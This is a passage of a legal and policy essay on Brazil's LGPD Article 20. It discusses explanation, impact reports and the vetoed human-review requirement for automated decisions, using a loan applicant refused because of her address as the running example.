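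The law also did not require anyone to show that a scoring model was statistically sound. Mattiuzzo counted this as a problem, while recognising the argument that the market will fill the gap, since a lender that turns away good borrowers loses money. That incentive is probably weaker than it sounds, because a lender soon notices when a borrower defaults but never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

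In credit scoring, then, explanation mainly helps consumers find errors in their data. A consumer who sees the information behind her score can recognise a debt that is not hers. But she would struggle to discover that the model is badly built or treats poor neighbourhoods unfairly, however clear the bureau's explanation is.

### An agenda for Brazil

Mattiuzzo's proposals respond to these gaps, and few of them depend on explanations to individuals. She wanted a strong, specialised regulator and recommended that Brazil examine two German rules. One requires credit scores to use a scientifically recognised statistical method. The other forbids scores based only on a person's address and requires companies to notify people before using their address data at all. She called the address rule a partial solution because it covers only one of many proxies. Both rules still have an advantage over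 Article 20 because they protect people who make no request.

Mattiuzzo placed particular weight on impact reports. Article 38 of the LGPD lets the ANPD order a controller to produce one, describing the data it collects, its methods, and its measures to reduce risk. She thought the law's success against algorithmic discrimination would depend on careful use of this power. The law protects trade secrets in these reports too, which she approved of because she did not want regulation to hamper innovation. Impact reports could suit her purposes better than the audit in Article 20, because the ANPD can ask for a report before anyone complains.

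The literature she reviewed also discusses audits, usually broader than the one in Article 20. The researcher Bryce Goodman proposed that outsiders inspect algorithms for risks and check whether safeguards exist. He accepted that an algorithm could pass an audit and still discriminate, but thought the audit's written record would reduce the danger. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, suggested reviewing systems before they start work, monitoring them while they run, and creating a national board to investigate disasters, modeled on the American board that investigates plane crashes.

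Liability was the least settled part of her agenda. Under the LGPD, controllers and operators must repair the harm they cause, and a person can claim the full amount from either if both took part directly in the processing. Mattiuzzo asked who should ultimately pay when engineers, designers and managers have all contributed to an algorithm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands" in 1994, and warned that people also use the computer as a scapegoat. The applicant can sue the bank and leave it to recover the money from others, so this question is less of a problem for her than proving that the bank wronged her.

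### The ANPD's consultation and its plans

The regulator could largely settle the dispute over paragraph 1 by specifying what controllers must disclose. The ANPD (2025) took a first step with Technical Note 12/2025, which summarises the responses to a consultation on AI and automated decisions held between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half of the participants answered on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data. The note records points of agreement and disagreement but does not state the regulator's final position.

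Participants agreed that people should get clear information in plain language, but disagreed on how much. Some favoured providing it in layers, with more detail for those who want it. Others warned that too much technical detail could weaken protective measures, and wanted the ANPD to give weight to a company's good faith and resources. Participants also disagreed about whether the LGPD requires companies to disclose their use of AI at all.

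In the discussion of access to data, one position was that access should not extend to all of a system's internal data, so that companies could protect their trade secrets. By contrast, one participant wanted people to be able to obtain detailed information about the inferences a system had drawn about them, and about the criteria, data and models behind those inferences. Some participants asked the ANPD not to make their contributions to the consultation public, citing commercial or industrial secrecy.

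The disagreement about correcting data may matter just as much to someone with a bad credit score. Some participants told the ANPD that the right to correction should cover only verifiable facts, not a system's probabilistic conclusions. One said that data inside a trained model could not be corrected without completely retraining it. These arguments come partly from interested parties, but they support Mattiuzzo's doubts about machine learning. A credit score is a probabilistic conclusion, so if the right to correction does not cover it, the applicant has to rely on explanation and review under Article 20.

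As of late 2026, the consultation does not appear to have produced a binding rule on Article 20. The subject falls under the AI item on the ANPD's agenda for 2025 and 2026, though some participants wanted the ANPD to leave such matters to Congress, which is considering an AI bill. According to an ANPD progress report, a 2025 resolution added items to that agenda and changed the order of priorities. The rights of data subjects are a separate item, listed first. They also come first among the enforcement themes that the ANPD (2025) proposed for 2026 and 2027 in Technical Note 54/2025, so enforcement could clarify the law before a regulation does. In Technical Note 20/2026, the ANPD (2026) records that its regulation department proposed an open consultation in May 2026 on what the agenda for 2027 and 2028 should contain.

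Until the regulator or the courts decide how to interpret paragraph 1, controllers will mostly choose their own interpretation. A bank that answers every request with the same page of general criteria can claim to have complied, and an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her will have to argue that it has not.

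## Whether a human must review the decision

An applicant who asks a bank to review an automatic refusal may receive another automatic refusal. Congress has twice included a requirement for human review in Article 20, and a different president removed it each time.

### How Article 20 lost its human reviewer

The LGPD of August 2018 let people request review "by a natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. On 28 December 2018, in its last days, Michel Temer's government issued Executive Order 869, which deleted those words. Such an order takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress confirms it, so Congress took up the subject again in 2019.

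Congress restored human review in a new paragraph 3, which Wimmer and Doneda quote. It required a natural person to carry out the review as the ANPD's regulations provided. The ANPD was to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing, so it could presumably have required less of a small startup than of a large bank. Wimmer and Doneda point out that these criteria concern the business and have little to do with protecting the autonomy of the person who asks for the review.

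President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019. According to an English summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), one reason was that human review would impair the business models of several companies, notably startups. In a passage of the veto quoted by Wimmer and Doneda, he also predicted that human review would interfere with lenders' risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit to consumers, with effects on inflation and even monetary policy.

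Those reasons describe the paragraph as exposing every automated decision to human review, which is true only in the sense that anyone could have asked for one. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month and receives 50 requests needs staff for only 50 reviews. The reasons also leave out the ANPD's power to adjust the duty to a company's size. The worry about startups had some basis, since a firm with no credit officers would have had to hire one, but the link to monetary policy looks far-fetched.

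The veto was one of nine that Bolsonaro made to the data protection bill. The nine vetoes worried civil society groups that work on privacy, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, a news report from before the vote. Deputies and senators upheld the veto on Article 20 in a joint session on 2 October 2019. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), a notice from the federal government's data-processing company, said that another machine could now do the review.

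Article 20 grants a right to review but doesn't say that a human must carry it out. Supporters of human review can argue that the veto removed an express duty without declaring that a machine is always enough. Their opponents can reply that Congress considered the wording and didn't keep it. The opponents seem to have the better argument on whether the law requires every controller to use a human reviewer. Even so, what a controller calls a review will not necessarily satisfy the article.

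### What a machine could review

The loan applicant in the earlier example earns more than her neighbours, but the bank judged her only by her address. If the bank reruns the same model on the same data, it will refuse her again, because the model still doesn't use her income. Rerunning the model helps only if something has changed, for instance if the bank had recorded the wrong street and has since corrected it.

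In a better automated review, the bank could ask her to upload her payslips and pass them to a second model that factors in income. That would be a real reconsideration even though no person took part.

An employee with the payslips could approve the loan as an exception, even if the bank's model has no field for income, but only if the bank lets employees overrule the model. An employee who can only re-enter the address does nothing a machine couldn't do. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the new information, which a suitable program could also use.

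The case for a human reviewer is stronger when an important fact is one that nobody planned for. Suppose the applicant missed several payments while caring for a dying parent and has since gone back to work. A loan officer can understand a letter explaining this and decide that the rule makes little sense in her case. Current AI systems can also read such a letter, so this advantage is smaller than it was in 2019. But the bank would still have to decide whether to let software depart from its lending policy, and who would be responsible for the result.

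Neither human nor automated review helps people who don't request one. If a bank refuses 100 people in a district, 70 of whom would have repaid, and five win a review, at least 65 good borrowers still have no loan. To help them, someone has to treat the five successful reviews as evidence about the model.

### Mattiuzzo's two statements

In 2019, Mendes and Mattiuzzo called for reviewers who understand the algorithmic process and have the power to change the decision. Ideally, they thought, a review would also lead to a re-examination of the system if the result was likely to recur or came from a fault in the system. They also wanted humans involved in testing a system before it made decisions about anyone.

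Few bank employees would meet all of these conditions. Someone in customer service may have the authority to grant a loan but not understand the model, and the engineer who understands it can't approve one. A small team could meet the conditions together, but a bank has little reason to pay for one under Article 20 in its present form.

In 2021 Mattiuzzo argued that algorithms can adequately make many kinds of decisions without human intervention. She wrote this after the veto, and her references include the record of Congress's vote on paragraph 3.

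The two statements are compatible if they apply to different stages. Software could decide thousands of routine applications, and people could review the few that applicants contest. The 2021 claim also covers only "many kinds" of decisions, so others may need a person from the start.

The 2019 article and Mattiuzzo's 2021 position are harder to reconcile on why the reviewer should be human. If the absence of a human is not a wrong in itself, as she held in 2021, human review needs some other justification. The obvious one in her framework is accountability, because someone at the bank should have to answer for a refusal and be able to reverse it. Human review is then a means to an end, and she would have little reason to insist on it where an automated check corrected more mistakes. The 2019 article takes the stronger position that the human role should guide the whole process, whichever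 remedy a country adopts. Mendes was its first author, which may account for some of the difference.

In her dissertation, Mattiuzzo had raised the more practical question of whether an authority would oversee the review or the company would only have to declare that it had carried one out. Article 20 doesn't settle this. A company could promise reviewers who meet all the 2019 conditions, and the applicant would have no way to check.

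### How often people overrule the machine

If human review is justified by its results, it matters how often reviewers correct mistakes. Mattiuzzo's case study of Polish labour offices provides some evidence. The offices used three profiles. The first was for people with adequate qualifications and no serious problems. The second was for people who had some skills but might, for example, have lost confidence after many years with one employer. The third was for people with serious problems in their lives, whom officials often regarded as passive.

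People in the third profile could be left with little help. The law allowed them ten forms of support, but these were expensive and hard to organise, and 38% of labour offices ran none of the special programmes meant for them. The algorithm also handled some circumstances crudely. Single parents were asked only whether they had access to childcare, so a mother who could arrange it once she had a job would look harder to employ than she was. A counsellor could have found this out with one more question.

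Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation research on which Mattiuzzo relied.

We can't tell from this figure how many of the profiles were wrong. Counsellors could have made few corrections because the algorithm was very good. Some also chose the answers themselves, so they may have steered the program to the profile they wanted and had no need to overrule it. But the question about childcare suggests that more than six profiles in a thousand were wrong. Wimmer and Doneda offer a likely explanation for such low rates. People widely believe that automated decisions are more accurate than human ones, so an official has to justify departing from the machine's answer but not accepting it.

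An experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025 is closer to the loan case. In it, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect.

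The participants were making first decisions, and a reviewer handling an applicant's complaint has more reason to be suspicious. Still, the result suggests that people can't be relied on to notice discrimination unprompted. The applicant judged by her address would do better with a reviewer who knew what to look for, which is roughly what Mendes and Mattiuzzo meant by understanding the process.

The low Polish figure also matters for the scope of Article 20. Mattiuzzo left open whether the article would cover such decisions, but thought that strictly speaking they were not totally automated. On that strict reading, a company could have an employee approve whatever the model recommends, and this useless check would take away the customer's right to a later review that might have helped.

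European data protection authorities address this problem in their guidelines on the GDPR. Wimmer and Doneda explain that a controller cannot avoid the European rule by giving a person a merely symbolic role. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. IAPP reports that some contributors to the ANPD's consultation wanted similar conditions in Brazil. In their view, human review should be meaningful where the law requires it, and the reviewer must be able to understand the logic of the decision and reverse it if necessary. These conditions are close to those Mendes and Mattiuzzo set in 2019, but so far they are only opinions submitted to the regulator.

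### Which decisions need a person

European law comes closest to mandatory human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR bans purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a statute authorises. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still offer human intervention and let the person give her view and contest the decision. Brazil allows such decisions and offers a review afterwards.

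A general right of this kind is simple to use. An applicant can have a person look at her case without proving that the model is opaque or that her case is unusual, and the bank knows in advance that it will need reviewers. But a company can satisfy a general duty with little effort, by using reviewers who approve nearly everything, unless somebody checks their work.

Wimmer and Doneda proposed a more selective approach and distinguished two kinds of failure in automated decisions. The first comes from bad data, faulty programming or poor perception. Their example is a Scottish football club, Inverness Caledonian Thistle, whose automatic cameras kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Better engineering can often fix such failures.

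Other failures arise because the decision depends on values or on an understanding of people that machines lack. In these cases, even a system with an excellent success rate might be the wrong decision-maker. Wimmer and Doneda considered human involvement in such decisions an ethical requirement in itself. Their examples include prison sentences and the allocation of hospital beds. Allocating hospital beds is also the difficult case for Mattiuzzo's reply to the dignity objection.

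They would base the level of human involvement on the nature of the decision and its consequences, including the risk of discrimination and whether the effects can be undone. A transparent system with little effect on fundamental rights could have less human involvement. So could one that the affected person helps to configure, such as a recommendation service whose users set their own filters. A right to review is of little use once harm is irreversible, so a person would have to step in beforehand when a decision could cause such harm.

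Under this approach, an ordinary loan decision would probably not need a human at the outset. The bank can reverse a refusal, and the decision rarely depends on compassion or moral judgment. But using her address raises the risk of discrimination, which favours a human review if she asks for one. The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to weigh these factors for every system. Wimmer and Doneda suggest impact assessments, with independent experts for the harder ethical questions. A bank that carries out its own assessment has an interest in finding that its system needs little human involvement.

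A third approach is to build protection into the model's design. The bank could test its model on past applications before using it, find that address alone excludes many people who would have repaid, and add income to the model. This would help most or all of the district's 70 good borrowers without any of them having to request a review. France has gone further for its public bodies. In a 2018 ruling that Wimmer and Doneda cite, its Constitutional Council held that an administrative decision about an individual may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and approval.

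Design and review can also support each other. Wimmer and Doneda cite work by Juliano Maranhão and colleagues on techniques for explaining complex models. These techniques let people simulate a decision and compare it with plausible alternatives, which gives an applicant better grounds for a challenge and a reviewer something to examine. Design seems the best protection against errors that affect whole groups, although a bank that tests its own model chooses what to test for. Individual review remains necessary for applicants with unusual circumstances, because designers can't foresee them all.

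### The AI bill and the courts

The AI bill before Congress, Bill 2338/2023, would partly restore what the veto removed. Under the text the Senate approved in December 2024, people affected by a high-risk AI system could demand an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The right to human review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of technology, so a company could still argue that its system didn't need a human reviewer. The loan applicant would benefit only if her lender's system counted as high-risk.

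In 2024 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice applied Article 20 as it stands to the case of a driver whom a ride-hailing company had removed from its app. It held that drivers can demand review of automated decisions that define their professional profile. It also accepted that a company may suspend a driver immediately over serious conduct and hear the driver's defence later. That is reasonable if a passenger may be in danger, but a driver who wins the review after a month has lost a month's income.
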